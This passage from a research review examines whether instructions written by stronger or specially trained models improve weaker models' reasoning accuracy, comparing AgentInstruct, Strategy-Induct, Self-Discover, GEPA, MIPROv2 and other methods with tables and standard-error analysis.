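| **Mean without Coin Flip and last letters** | 15.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| **Median** | 15.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Llama-2-70b-chat's mean gain of 7.5 points becomes a loss of 0.4 without Coin Flip. GPT-3.5 Turbo's mean gain falls from 7.8 points to 1.5 without Coin Flip and the last-letter task. Dropping the best results after seeing them biases the comparison against the method, but the median gains over all the reasoning datasets are also close to zero. On a typical reasoning dataset, these two models did about as well with the fixed phrase as with GPT-4's instruction.

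The web search contributed little to these gains. It found nothing relevant for five of the 12 datasets (AddSub, SingleEq, AQuA, Coin Flip and last letters), yet those five account for 92% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's total gain. Llama-2-70b-chat had a small net loss on the other seven.

Vicuna-13b, by contrast, gained on 11 of the 12 datasets, and removing any one or two of them hardly changes its average. Its largest gains were on simple arithmetic, where its scores roughly doubled on AddSub (29.1% to 60.8%) and SingleEq (29.1% to 63.4%). On the harder GSM8K problems it gained only 5.1 points. The instructions may have improved its reasoning where the steps were easy enough for it. It may also be that Vicuna-13b could already add and subtract, but often failed to reason or to give a readable answer when prompted only with "Let's think step by step".

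The experiment can't separate these explanations, partly because AgentInstruct both adds GPT-4's instruction and replaces the short phrase with a fuller human-written request for an explanation that ends with the correct answer. No run combines the fuller request with an empty or generic instruction. The researchers also gave Vicuna-13b no marker between the user's turn and the model's, and the Llama-2 models often failed to reason properly without one. If Vicuna-13b had the same problem, an explicit request for an explanation may have helped it more than GPT-4's advice did.

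### Where the instructions lowered accuracy

The largest loss came on a RAFT task about systematic reviews, which are surveys of all the research on a question. The model reads a paper's title and abstract and decides whether to include the paper in a particular review. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 38 of 40 questions right (95.0%) with the step-by-step phrase and only 5 (12.5%) with GPT-4's instruction. Even with so few questions, this drop is too large to be due to chance.

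GPT-4's instruction tells the model to check whether the paper fits the review's topic and meets its inclusion criteria, but doesn't state the topic or the criteria. The review is probably one on how to increase charitable donations, which *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) lists in its references. The step-by-step prompt included HELM's instruction, which presumably supplied the missing details.

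In the printed example, Llama-2-70b-chat read an abstract about why people become teachers, treated the review as one about teaching, and included the paper. A model that does this with every abstract will include nearly everything. All five models scored 15% or less with this instruction. So a score far below guessing doesn't always come from bad formatting, because here the model gave a permitted answer to the wrong question.

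Two other RAFT instructions have similar gaps. One task is to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. GPT-4's instruction refers to the labels in the prompt, but they appear only in the second prompt, after the model has finished reasoning. Llama-2-70b-chat produced a category that doesn't exist, "Transaction Issues", and repeated it even when the second prompt listed the real ones. In a task about identifying AI safety research, the instruction directs the model to the "Label field", which the question omits because it holds the correct answer. Llama-2-70b-chat's score fell from 80.0% to 60.0%.

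The same instruction can also help one model and harm another. On the version of NaturalQuestions that supplies a passage with each question, Llama-2-70b-chat rose from 57.7 to 67.4, while GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 63.9 to 50.5. The score is based on word overlap with the reference answer, so extra words lower it. GPT-4's instruction was to give a concise answer but also "a coherent and fluent piece of text". Perhaps GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote longer answers as a result, though the paper doesn't report their length.

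On SVAMP, a set of math word problems, GPT-4's instructions told the model to answer in complete sentences. This was poor advice because the scoring program takes the first number from a ten-token reply. Llama-2-70b-chat lost 6.3 points on SVAMP.

### How much one run can show

Standard error measures how much a score would typically vary with a different random sample of questions. For a score p (as a fraction) on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and 6.3 points with 40. Individual RAFT tasks are therefore too small to show effects unless they are very large.

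This formula leaves out how much the scores would vary if GPT-4 wrote the instruction again from the same inputs. The researchers report no scores for this, but CivilComments offers a rough substitute. This dataset asks whether online comments are toxic and divides them into nine groups by whom they mention, such as women or Muslims. GPT-4 wrote a separate instruction for each group. Llama-2-70b-chat's gain over step-by-step prompting ranged from −0.7 points on comments about women to 16.5 on comments about Christians. Some of that range may come from differences between the comments rather than the instructions. Still, it suggests that a gain of a few points from one instruction on one dataset may depend on luck.

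The researchers used 50 questions for checking and then left them in the final test. On datasets with 1,000 questions, this can change the score by at most five points, and the real effect is surely much smaller. But 50 questions make up 13% of AddSub. A RAFT task has only 40 questions, so the researchers may have seen all of them while adjusting the prompts. They fixed some problems that hurt the simpler prompts, such as the last-letter rule, but may have missed others.

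### Dataset information without an instruction

On three datasets, the researchers gave Llama-2-70b-chat the information GPT-4 had used to write its instructions: the dataset's name, the question template, the possible outputs and the replies from the web search. They tried this with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also varied how the instructions were written. The table adds standard errors calculated from the number of questions. The standard errors for NarrativeQA are upper limits because it gives partial credit.

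| Prompt for Llama-2-70b-chat | AddSub (395) | IMDB (1,000) | NarrativeQA (355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 36.2 ± 2.4 | 43.5 ± 1.6 | 45.9 ± 2.6 |
| Plain, with dataset information | 65.3 ± 2.4 | 93.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 2.5 |
| Step by step | 73.2 ± 2.2 | 89.0 ± 1.0 | 62.3 ± 2.6 |
| Step by step, with dataset information | 71.6 ± 2.3 | 90.5 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 2.6 |
| Instruction by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.2 ± 2.2 | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 63.5 ± 2.6 |
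| Instruction by GPT-4, without example inputs | 72.4 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 1.0 | 60.1 ± 2.6 |
| Instruction by GPT-4 | 79.5 ± 2.0 | 94.0 ± 0.8 | 65.0 ± 2.5 |

The second row is strong evidence for task specification. On IMDB, the raw information raised accuracy over the plain prompt by 49.9 points, with no instruction and no request to reason. GPT-4's instruction with reasoning raised it by 50.5 points, and the 0.6-point difference is well within the margin of error. On NarrativeQA, the raw information alone gave the highest score. Under that dataset's template, the model must give the answer "without any additional information", which suits a score that penalizes extra words.

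On AddSub, the raw information provided 29.1 of the 43.3 points, even though the web search had found nothing useful about that dataset. The model received little more than a name and a template with blanks for numbers and objects, neither of which explains how to add. Its accuracy most likely rose because it began to give answers that the scoring program could read. The remaining 14.2 points came only when the model also reasoned and had GPT-4's instruction.

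Crispino and colleagues instead conclude from the same experiment that the benefit comes from turning the information into clear instructions that guide the reasoning, and that the raw information may act as noise. When they added it to the step-by-step prompt, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on IMDB but fell by 1.6 on AddSub and 4.1 on NarrativeQA. GPT-4's instructions beat the step-by-step prompt alone on all three.

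The instructions beat step-by-step prompting with raw information by 7.9 points on AddSub and 3.5 on IMDB, and each gap is more than twice its standard error. This is a fair reply to the claim that the information alone explains the whole gain. But the raw information is a poor task specification. For IMDB, it includes a list of seven database files irrelevant to judging a review. The result shows that tidy text works better than cluttered text when the model also has to reason, but the tidy text can still work by making the task and its answers clear.

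The instructions also lost their advantage when GPT-4 wrote them without example inputs, and so without a template of the questions. All three scores fell slightly below those for the step-by-step phrase. GPT-4 still had the dataset's name and the possible outputs and could search the web. Apparently it also needed the question template to write useful instructions, which again points to task description as a source of the gain. Each dataset had only one new instruction in this comparison, so some of the difference may be chance.

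The table gives less support to the idea that the instructions have to come from a much stronger model. GPT-4's instructions beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 4.3, 1.4 and 1.5 points, and each difference is less than twice its standard error. GPT-3.5 Turbo also wrote its instructions in a single call with no web search, so even these small differences may not be due to GPT-4 being the stronger model.

A better test of specification would add one plain sentence to the step-by-step prompt, naming the task and the permitted answers. The researchers didn't run this test on the three datasets, but the RAFT comparison comes close because its step-by-step prompt already included HELM's task instructions. On RAFT, GPT-4's instructions raised the average scores of the three Llama-2 models by 8.2, 13.6 and 37.2 points, and the largest model gained the most. They lowered Vicuna-13b's average by 3.1 points and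 GPT-3.5 Turbo's by 9.1. The systematic review task accounted for 7.5 of those 9.1 points.

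## Instructions written from example questions without answers

The AgentInstruct experiments changed several things at once. Strategy-Induct, the method that Chen and colleagues presented in 2026, allows a cleaner comparison because its prompts describe the answer format in the same words with or without a generated instruction. Answer format should therefore explain much less of any gain. Strategy-Induct also requires less material than AgentInstruct. The model that writes the instructions receives three example questions and a short name for the task, but no answers or web pages.

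### From three questions to one instruction

Call the example questions x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the short task name d. For each question, the writer model gets a fixed request P_S to plan a solution without carrying it out. It returns a strategy:

sᵢ = LLM(P_S, d, xᵢ)

The writer model then gets a second fixed request, P_I, together with the three pairs S = {(s₁, x₁), (s₂, x₂), (s₃, x₃)}. From these it writes one instruction for the whole task:

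P = LLM(P_I, d, S)

The target model reads this instruction before each new question x* and gives its answer:

y* = LLM(P, x*)

Only the last step repeats for each question, so writing the instruction takes four calls however many questions follow. Three examples worked better than one in 19 of 20 comparisons on the first dataset described below, and five brought no consistent improvement.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a sarcasm task called "snarks", in which the model must pick the sarcastic one of two nearly identical statements. In one pair, the speaker worries about what a poor man will do without his job, or without his yacht. Gemini 2.0 Flash's strategy was to treat losing a job as serious and a yacht as a luxury, so pity for the yacht's owner suggests sarcasm. In another pair, someone has worked for years and won "only" a $50,000 scholarship, or only a $50 one. Here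 the strategy was to compare the effort with the reward. In the third pair, the speaker recommends not being poor, or not being rude, as the easier way to live.

The resulting instruction has five steps: check statement A for signs such as irony, exaggeration and satire; do the same for statement B; compare the two; choose one; and output its letter.

With this instruction, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 76% of the questions correctly, up from 40% when it was prompted to choose a strategy for each question first. The researchers attribute the gain to the instruction combining several signs of sarcasm, while each strategy covers only one. But in their own results, an instruction written from example questions alone also scored 76%, so it is doubtful that the strategies mattered here. The 40% is also a low point of comparison, because the model scored about 50% with zero-shot chain of thought, the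 same as guessing.

### Fifty wins, three ties and seven losses

The researchers tested 18 models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and GPT families, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025. They ran o3 mini at three levels of reasoning effort, which brought the total to 20 settings. In the main tests, each model followed an instruction it had written itself.

The researchers used three datasets. BBH-Induct has 23 tasks adapted from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that were difficult for earlier language models. Evals-Induct has 24 tasks, such as solving anagrams and finding checkmate in one move, from a public OpenAI collection. The shift cipher dataset covers all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet. To save money, the researchers sampled 25 questions per task.

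Strategy-Induct beat zero-shot chain of thought in 50 of the 60 comparisons, tied in three and lost in seven. The table gives the average gains, calculated from the reported scores. The last column is for instructions written from the example questions without strategies.

| Dataset | Wins, ties, losses | Average gain | Average gain without strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH-Induct | 19, 0, 1 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
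| Evals-Induct | 15, 0, 5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Shift cipher | 16, 3, 1 | 8.2 | 6.3 |

Counting wins gives a gain of 27 points the same weight as a gain of 0.06, and both occur here. Each model's score on BBH-Induct is based on about 675 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a gain of two or three points for one model could be chance. Nineteen wins out of 20 are much harder to explain by chance, even if the models answered the same questions. The evidence for a gain is weaker on Evals-Induct.

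The strategies seem to account for most of the small gain on BBH-Induct but less than a quarter of the larger gain on the cipher.

### Questions with their task statement removed

BBH-Induct favors generated instructions because Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *INDUCT-LEARN*, built it by deleting the parts of BIG-Bench Hard questions that explain the task. For example, one original question asks for a film similar to *Minority Report*, *Total Recall*, *Inside Out* and *Forrest Gump*. The modified question lists these four films and four options, but doesn't ask anything. Under zero-shot chain of thought, the only explanation the model gets is the short task name, "Similar Movie Recommendation". A generated instruction that restores the missing question can therefore help even if its advice about how to answer is useless.

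This happened on the sarcasm task. With zero-shot chain of thought, five models chose the right statement 32% of the time or less, which is well below chance, so they seem to have been answering a different question.

One printed example shows GPT-4o doing this. Of its two statements, one recommends defeating a stronger force by fighting on their terms, and the other by fighting on your own. With the heading "Snarks (Sarcasm Detection)" but no full instruction, GPT-4o explained why fighting on the enemy's terms is a bad idea, then chose the other statement as the better advice. With a full instruction, it again judged that fighting on the enemy's terms makes no sense, but took that as a sign of sarcasm and answered correctly. Its judgment of the statements hardly changed, but it now understood that it had to pick the sarcastic one.

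The average gain on this task over the 20 settings was about 27 points. This one task out of 23 accounts for about 1.2 of the 3.3 points gained on BBH-Induct, more than a third.

The earlier paper also tested the human-written instructions that came with the original datasets. These can be very short. The one for the film task is a single sentence asking for films similar to those listed. The averages below cover eight models on BBH-Induct. In this test, the writer models saw nine example questions with answers.

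| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Short task name | 44.1 |
| Short task name, step by step | 52.0 |
| Human-written instruction | 56.0 |
| Instruction the model wrote for itself | 57.5 |

On average, the models' own instructions were only 1.5 points better than the human ones, so a plain statement of the task would bring most of the benefit. But Mixtral 8x22B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 8 to 10 points higher with their own instructions, while the other five models did better with the human text. The more capable models apparently added something useful to the task statement. Part of it may have been a list of numbered steps, which leads a model to reason before it answers.

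Chen and colleagues also tried Strategy-Induct on 350 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions in 14 subjects that already state what they ask. Across 17 settings, the median gain over zero-shot chain of thought was 0.6 points, or two questions. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash gained much (7.1 points). The small gains are consistent with the instructions mainly supplying a missing task statement. But MMLU-Pro also depends more on knowledge, which three unanswered questions can't provide, so it isn't a clean test of that explanation.

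### The shift cipher and the reasoning models

In the shift cipher task, the model decodes a word by moving each letter back a set number of places. With a shift of three, "fkrrvhg" becomes "choosed" (the words come from a list of likely letter strings and are not always real English). This task is better evidence than sarcasm that an instruction can improve a model's method. A capable model can already tell from the name "Shift Cipher" what kind of task it is, so a fuller description should matter less.

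Models that could already decode some of the words gained the most. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 30.4% to 57.6% and Llama 3.3 70B from 34.2% to 56.0%. Four of the weakest models stayed below 4% with or without the instruction, and the strongest had little room to improve. GPT-4o mini fell from 77.4% to 66.6% with its own instruction, the largest loss in the main experiment.

Among the largest models, the gains were greater for uncommon shifts than for those common in text, such as 13. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instructions reminded models to continue from the other end of the alphabet when they passed "a" or "z". This could plausibly have improved the models' procedure, but they did not test it by removing the reminder. Wording also affected models' performance at a shift of ten, where GPT-4o did worse because it often miscounted the positions of "s" and "t".

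Models that reason at length before answering gained less. Over BBH-Induct and Evals-Induct together, o3 mini's average gain was 0.7 points.

| o3 mini's reasoning effort | BBH-Induct | Evals-Induct | Shift cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 | −1.0 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 1.0 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| High | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

o3 mini's average gain from the instructions over the three datasets falls from 1.7 points at low reasoning effort to 0.8 at high effort, partly because the model already decodes nearly all the cipher words without an instruction. The paper still argues that stronger reasoning models tend to benefit more, because o3 mini's record improves from two wins and a loss at low effort to two wins and a tie at high effort.

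### Whether the writer must be stronger than the target

Chen and colleagues then had models follow one another's instructions on BBH-Induct. The table compares some of these results with the gains from each target model's own instructions. The numbers in brackets are the models' zero-shot chain-of-thought scores, a rough measure of how good each model is at these tasks.

| Target model | Writer model | Gain from this writer | Gain from own instructions |
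|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (62.0) | GPT-4o (84.1) | 7.88 | 3.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (82.1) | GPT-4o (84.1) | 5.33 | 6.90 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (85.0) | GPT-4o (84.1) | 3.95 | 3.48 |
| GPT-4o (84.1) | Mistral Large 2 (82.0) | 4.63 | 3.53 |
| GPT-4o (84.1) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (83.6) | 5.62 | 3.53 |
| Mistral Small 2 (70.1) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (87.3) | 8.47 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Small 3 (75.1) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (87.3) | 8.81 | 5.34 |

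Instructions from a stronger model clearly helped some of the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B gained more than twice as much from GPT-4o's instructions as from its own, and Mistral Small 2 gained almost nothing from its own instructions but did improve with another model's. Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better with its own, but the gap of 1.6 points is only about 11 questions.

The writer doesn't have to be stronger than the target, however. GPT-4o gained more from the instructions of two models that scored slightly below it than from its own, though the differences were one and two points and could be due to chance. Similarly, o3 mini at low and medium effort gained more from Llama 3.1 405B's instructions than from its own, although o3 mini did better on these tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that another model's instructions may contain a different approach to the problem.

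The model that writes the instructions seems to need some minimum ability. Instructions by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B were less effective and sometimes lowered other models' scores. The paper concludes that the writing model's accuracy on the tasks matters more than its size, because Gemini 2.0 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar accuracy and wrote instructions of similar quality.

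A stronger model's instructions can lower a weaker model's accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, wrote the instructions that helped the two Mistral models so much, but the same model's instructions lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had gained 5.2 points from instructions it wrote itself. The researchers think Flash Thinking's instructions had too many steps for Flash Lite to follow, for example when it had to keep track of objects that people swap.

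They also conclude from the Llama results that smaller models benefit more from detailed instructions. Smaller models did gain more percentage points, but the smallest model also had the most errors to correct. GPT-4o's instructions removed about 21% of the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller share than the 30% for the 70B model and 26% for the 405B model.

*INDUCT-LEARN* had earlier tested a grid of writers and targets, and weak writers did better there. On BBH-Induct, prompts from every writer improved the other models, and even Llama 3 8B's prompts raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 3.4 points. But these prompts also contained solved examples, and the researchers could use known answers to discard examples the writer got wrong. On the harder Evals-Induct tasks, prompts from weak writers still misled some targets.

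Later work with other kinds of prompts gives less support to borrowing instructions from another model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models received advice distilled from their own reasoning or from another model's. Their own advice raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and another model's raised it by 1.3. On two of the four programming tasks, another model's advice lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimized for each of 11 models on all the others, using 400 difficult questions about whether one text follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average.

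The difference probably arises because prompt optimization corrects one model's mistakes, which another model may not make. Strategy-Induct's writer, by contrast, is not given the target's answers, so its instructions are mostly about the task, which is the same for every model. This explanation also fits the small and uncertain difference between GPT-4's and GPT-3.5 Turbo's instructions in the AgentInstruct experiments.

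### Reasoning plans that move between models

Passing a plan from one model to another predates Strategy-Induct. *Self-Discover* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, February 2024) also had a model write a plan for a task from a few questions without answers. The model starts with 39 general pieces of advice, such as breaking a problem into smaller parts. It selects the useful ones, rewrites them for the task and turns them into a form with named blanks. The target model then fills in the blanks in order for each question.

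For the task of identifying shapes from drawing commands, the form has fields for the start and end of each line and whether the path closes. In the printed example, when prompted with the step-by-step phrase, the model missed that the path was closed and answered "kite". When it filled in the form, it counted seven points on a closed path and answered "heptagon".

When models used their own plans, Self-Discover raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard over chain of thought, from 75% to 81% for GPT-4 and from 60% to 67% for PaLM 2-L, a Google model. The researchers then moved plans between models in both directions. GPT-4 did better on three of four tasks with plans by the weaker PaLM 2-L than with prompts that an optimization method had found using PaLM 2-L and labelled examples. This comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done with its own plans.

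GPT-4's plans raised the weaker Llama 2 70B from 42% with chain of thought to 52% on a task about ambiguous pronouns. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 51% to 56% on a geometry task, but that result isn't zero-shot because the prompt included three solved examples. Each result comes from a single task. When the researchers asked Llama 2 to write its own plans, it produced poor ones, which agrees with the later finding that a model needs some minimum ability to write good instructions.

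A model can write a correct plan and still get the answer wrong. In a separate test, PaLM 2-L wrote plans for 200 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers judged 87.5% of the plans correct, meaning that a human expert could solve the problem by following them. The model solved only about half of the problems, and calculation errors caused about three quarters of its failures.

*INDUCT-LEARN* also found no advantage for Self-Discover. Over eight models on BBH-Induct, Self-Discover's plans averaged 49.1%, below the 52.0% for a prompt that gave the short task name and a request to reason step by step. BBH-Induct omits the task statements, which may have hurt Self-Discover because the model writing the plans had less information to use.

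### Small writers trained for the job

If writing useful instructions is a different skill from solving problems, a small model might learn it. Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST* (short for weak-to-strong transfer), trained a writer model with 1.5 billion parameters to help a target model with 7 billion on mathematics. The writer produces an instruction for a question, and the target answers it several times. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the writer's weights to make helpful instructions more likely. The reward for an instruction is

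r = (1/K) Σ g(yₖ) − s

where g(yₖ) is the score of the target's k-th answer, K is the number of answers (10 in the mathematics experiments) and s is the target's average score without an instruction. The reward is positive only if the instruction helps.

The writer improved a target model that was better at mathematics than the writer itself, but only after this training. Larger untrained writers were not reliable. Instructions by GPT-4o mini slightly lowered scores on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and on a test of helpful and harmless replies. Ge and colleagues conclude that models of any size can write instructions that mislead other models.

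The main reported gains are 98% on a set of competition problems and 45% on GSM8K. These are evidently relative changes rather than percentage points, so a rise from 20% correct to 39.6% would count as 98%. The 7-billion-parameter mathematics model was an exception on GSM8K, where it did not do best with the trained writer's instructions. Each instruction is a hint for a single question, so it can contain part of the solution.

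Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, found the same pattern with newer models on tax calculations. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with advice from an untrained adviser and 76.8% after the adviser was trained. The trained adviser also raised the stronger GPT-5.2 from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The adviser wrote separate advice for each question, after reading the model's first attempt at it. The test set had only 25 examples.

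*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, October 2026) is the closest test of task-level instructions. It trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write one prompt for a whole set of questions. The prompts were for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about twice as many parameters, run at its low reasoning setting. The prompt-writing model was given ten of gpt-oss-20b's answers, marked right or wrong, so this method needs labels, unlike Strategy-Induct. The table compares the trained model's prompts with those that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading models of mid-2026, wrote from the same information.

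| Benchmark | Baseline prompt | Untrained 9B writer | Trained 9B writer | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles) | 34.8 | 40.3 | 51.6 | 44.8 | 41.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 15.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| PlanBench (stacking blocks) | 5.2 | 22.3 | 46.6 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| JustLogic | 48.4 | 50.0 | 53.0 to 54.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |

The small model trained to write prompts beat both much stronger models on the first two benchmarks. Even the untrained version beat the baseline on every benchmark, so the warning from Ge and colleagues doesn't apply in every case. Seeing the target model's mistakes may have kept it from writing misleading prompts.

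The trained writer had an advantage on the first three benchmarks because the researchers had trained a separate copy on each. None of the copies had been trained on JustLogic, and both stronger models wrote better prompts for it than the trained writer did. General ability still helped a model write prompts for an unfamiliar task.

Singhal and colleagues also had the puzzle-trained writer produce prompts for five other target models, after reading those models' answers. Its prompts raised the average accuracy of gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the training target, by 12.3 points. They added only 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano and lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B by 1.7 to 3.4 points. The writer seems to have learned mostly how to instruct one family of models.

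## Instructions revised after seeing the weaker model's mistakes

In methods such as AgentInstruct and Strategy-Induct, a model writes an instruction once and gets no feedback on whether it works. Prompt optimization adds this feedback by having a program score the target model's answers on labelled examples, after which the writer model tries again. Automatic Prompt Engineer (2022) mainly used the scores to choose among candidate instructions. Newer methods also show the writer model what the target model got wrong, so that it can revise the instruction.

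An instruction writer that saw the weaker model's mistakes could have avoided some of the harm described earlier, such as that from GPT-4's advice to answer math problems in complete sentences when the marking program read only the first number. But revising the instructions can therefore raise a score by fixing the form of the answers, by teaching a better method, or both.

### One cycle of GEPA

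*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimizer that the four 2026 studies described below also tested. GEPA starts with a simple prompt and splits the labelled examples into a learning set and a comparison set. It then repeats five steps.

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool. For each question in the comparison set, it notes which prompts have the best score so far. It drops any prompt that another one dominates, then draws one of the rest at random. A prompt that leads on twice as many questions is twice as likely to come up.
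2. The target model uses this prompt to answer a small batch of questions from the learning set.
3. A program scores the answers and adds comments where it can, such as the error message from a piece of code that failed to run.
4. The writer model reads the prompt, the target model's reasoning and answers, the scores and the comments. It looks for the cause of the failures and rewrites the prompt.
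5. The target model answers the same batch with the new prompt. If the average score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to the pool and scores it on the whole comparison set. Otherwise it discards the prompt.

When the budget of test runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

The rule in the first step keeps prompts that are mediocre overall but better than the others on some questions. With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, GEPA gained 12.4 points across four benchmarks when it used this rule and 6.1 points when it always revised the prompt with the best average score.

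Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 and Qwen3 8B's from 45.2 to 54.9. The largest gain for GPT-4.1 Mini, from 38.0 to 69.0, was on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from more than one document. In one step of this task, the model reads a summary of the first search results and writes a second query. The starting prompt for this step only named the input and output fields. GEPA's prompt explains that the query should find what the first search missed, and that repeating the original question won't help. For example, if the summary gives the population of a parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

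This advice is sensible, but much of it describes the task, which the starting prompt did not do. Without HotpotQA, GPT-4.1 Mini's average gain falls from 12.2 points to 8.4.

Prompts that GEPA developed using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, so the instructions did not have to come from the stronger model.

Agrawal and colleagues also used the search to find a prompt that lowers accuracy without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the original request and answer format but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. With it, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition math problems fell from 76% to 10%. Most of the model's replies ended with the placeholder "<final answer>", copied from the format instruction, instead of an actual answer, so the model probably hadn't become much worse at math.

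### MIPROv2 and the choice between instructions and examples

MIPROv2, an older optimizer from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024), selects prompts rather than revising them in response to particular mistakes. First, a model answers training questions, and the program keeps the correct solutions as possible examples. A writer model then proposes several instructions, based on a summary of the data and some of these examples. Finally, a statistical search tries combinations of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to choose the next one. One variant searches over instructions only.

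In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote instructions for Llama 3 8B. Solved examples usually helped more than instructions did. When the model had to identify species of iris from measurements, examples raised its accuracy from 40.9% to 94.1%, while optimized instructions lowered it to 36.4%. The exception was a version of HotpotQA with special rules for how to write different kinds of answers, such as names and dates. An instruction can list all of these rules, including ones that a few examples would miss. Instructions raised the score from 6.0 to 14.6, while examples raised it only to 10.4.

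### Zero-shot prompts that depend on labelled data

Both optimizers can produce a prompt that contains no solved examples. The target model then works zero-shot in the literal sense, but the optimizer used labelled data to find the prompt. Such a result shows that a search with known answers can find a prompt that brings the model to a certain accuracy. It doesn't show that a stronger model could have written that prompt without the answers, unlike in Strategy-Induct, where the writer was given none. A fair comparison would also give the simpler methods the same labelled data, for example as solved examples in the prompt.

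Information from the labels can also end up in the prompt. In *GFLOWPO*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write prompts, using the target model's scores on labelled examples as the reward. Some of the prompts it wrote consist mostly of solved examples. The one for classifying film reviews, for instance, includes five review snippets with their answers.

In one experiment by Cho and colleagues, Qwen3 8B wrote prompts for the much stronger GPT-4.1. They used six BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which GPT-4.1 had room to improve, so the gains would probably be smaller on a typical task. They chose the tasks before running any optimizer, which means they didn't select the ones where their method worked. GPT-4.1 averaged 71.2% with a zero-shot prompt, 71.2% with human-written prompts and 71.5% with solved examples. It averaged 76.8% with GEPA and 77.5% with GFlowPO, and the difference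 between these two optimizers could easily be chance.

A large part of GFlowPO's gain may come from one task, identifying a shape from drawing commands. A human-written prompt that told the model to count the corners and edges scored 65%, and GFlowPO's prompt scored 88%. GFlowPO's prompt also tells the model to count corners, but it adds a list of answer letters, such as C for a hexagon and F for an octagon. If this prompt is typical, this task alone accounts for almost four of the 6.3 points gained on average. The letters match the order of the options in this dataset, so following the list would produce wrong answers if the order changed.

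### Eight models and 1,118 chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of a strong model writing instructions for weaker ones. It uses 1,118 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, half for optimizing the instructions and half for the final test. The model receiving the instructions reads a position in text form and a list of every legal move, then replies with one move. Some puzzles require up to five moves, and the model gets credit only if it finds them all.

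The writer was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55.4% of the test puzzles itself. Every target model started with the same instruction: "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers tried six optimizers, with three runs of each. COPRO rewrites the instruction using only the scores. BootstrapFewShot and BootstrapRandomSearch add solved puzzles as examples and don't use the writer. GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA can change both the instruction and the examples. SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then either writes a rule or adds a successful attempt as an example.

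The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The second column is the share of moves that were illegal or unreadable with the starting prompt.

| Target model | Illegal moves | Starting prompt | Best optimizer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 (SIMBA) | 0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 9.3 (GEPA) | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 (GEPA) | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 (GEPA) | 0.7 |
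| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.3 | 14.5 | 16.3 (GEPA) | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 4.9 | 26.3 | 33.9 (SIMBA) | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.5 | 31.7 | 31.7 (unchanged) | 0.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.0 | 31.9 | 32.7 (SIMBA) | 0.8 |

Only Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite had statistically significant gains. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of optimization because it shows the best of six optimizers, chosen by final test score. Gains as small as those of GPT-4o Mini, Haiku and Muse Spark could easily come from this selection. Of the 47 combinations of model and optimizer, 14 produced a significant gain and 16 lowered the average score.

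Even Flash Lite's gain closes only about a quarter of the gap between it and the model that wrote the instructions. Jev's two-point gain equals about 11 more puzzles solved out of 559.

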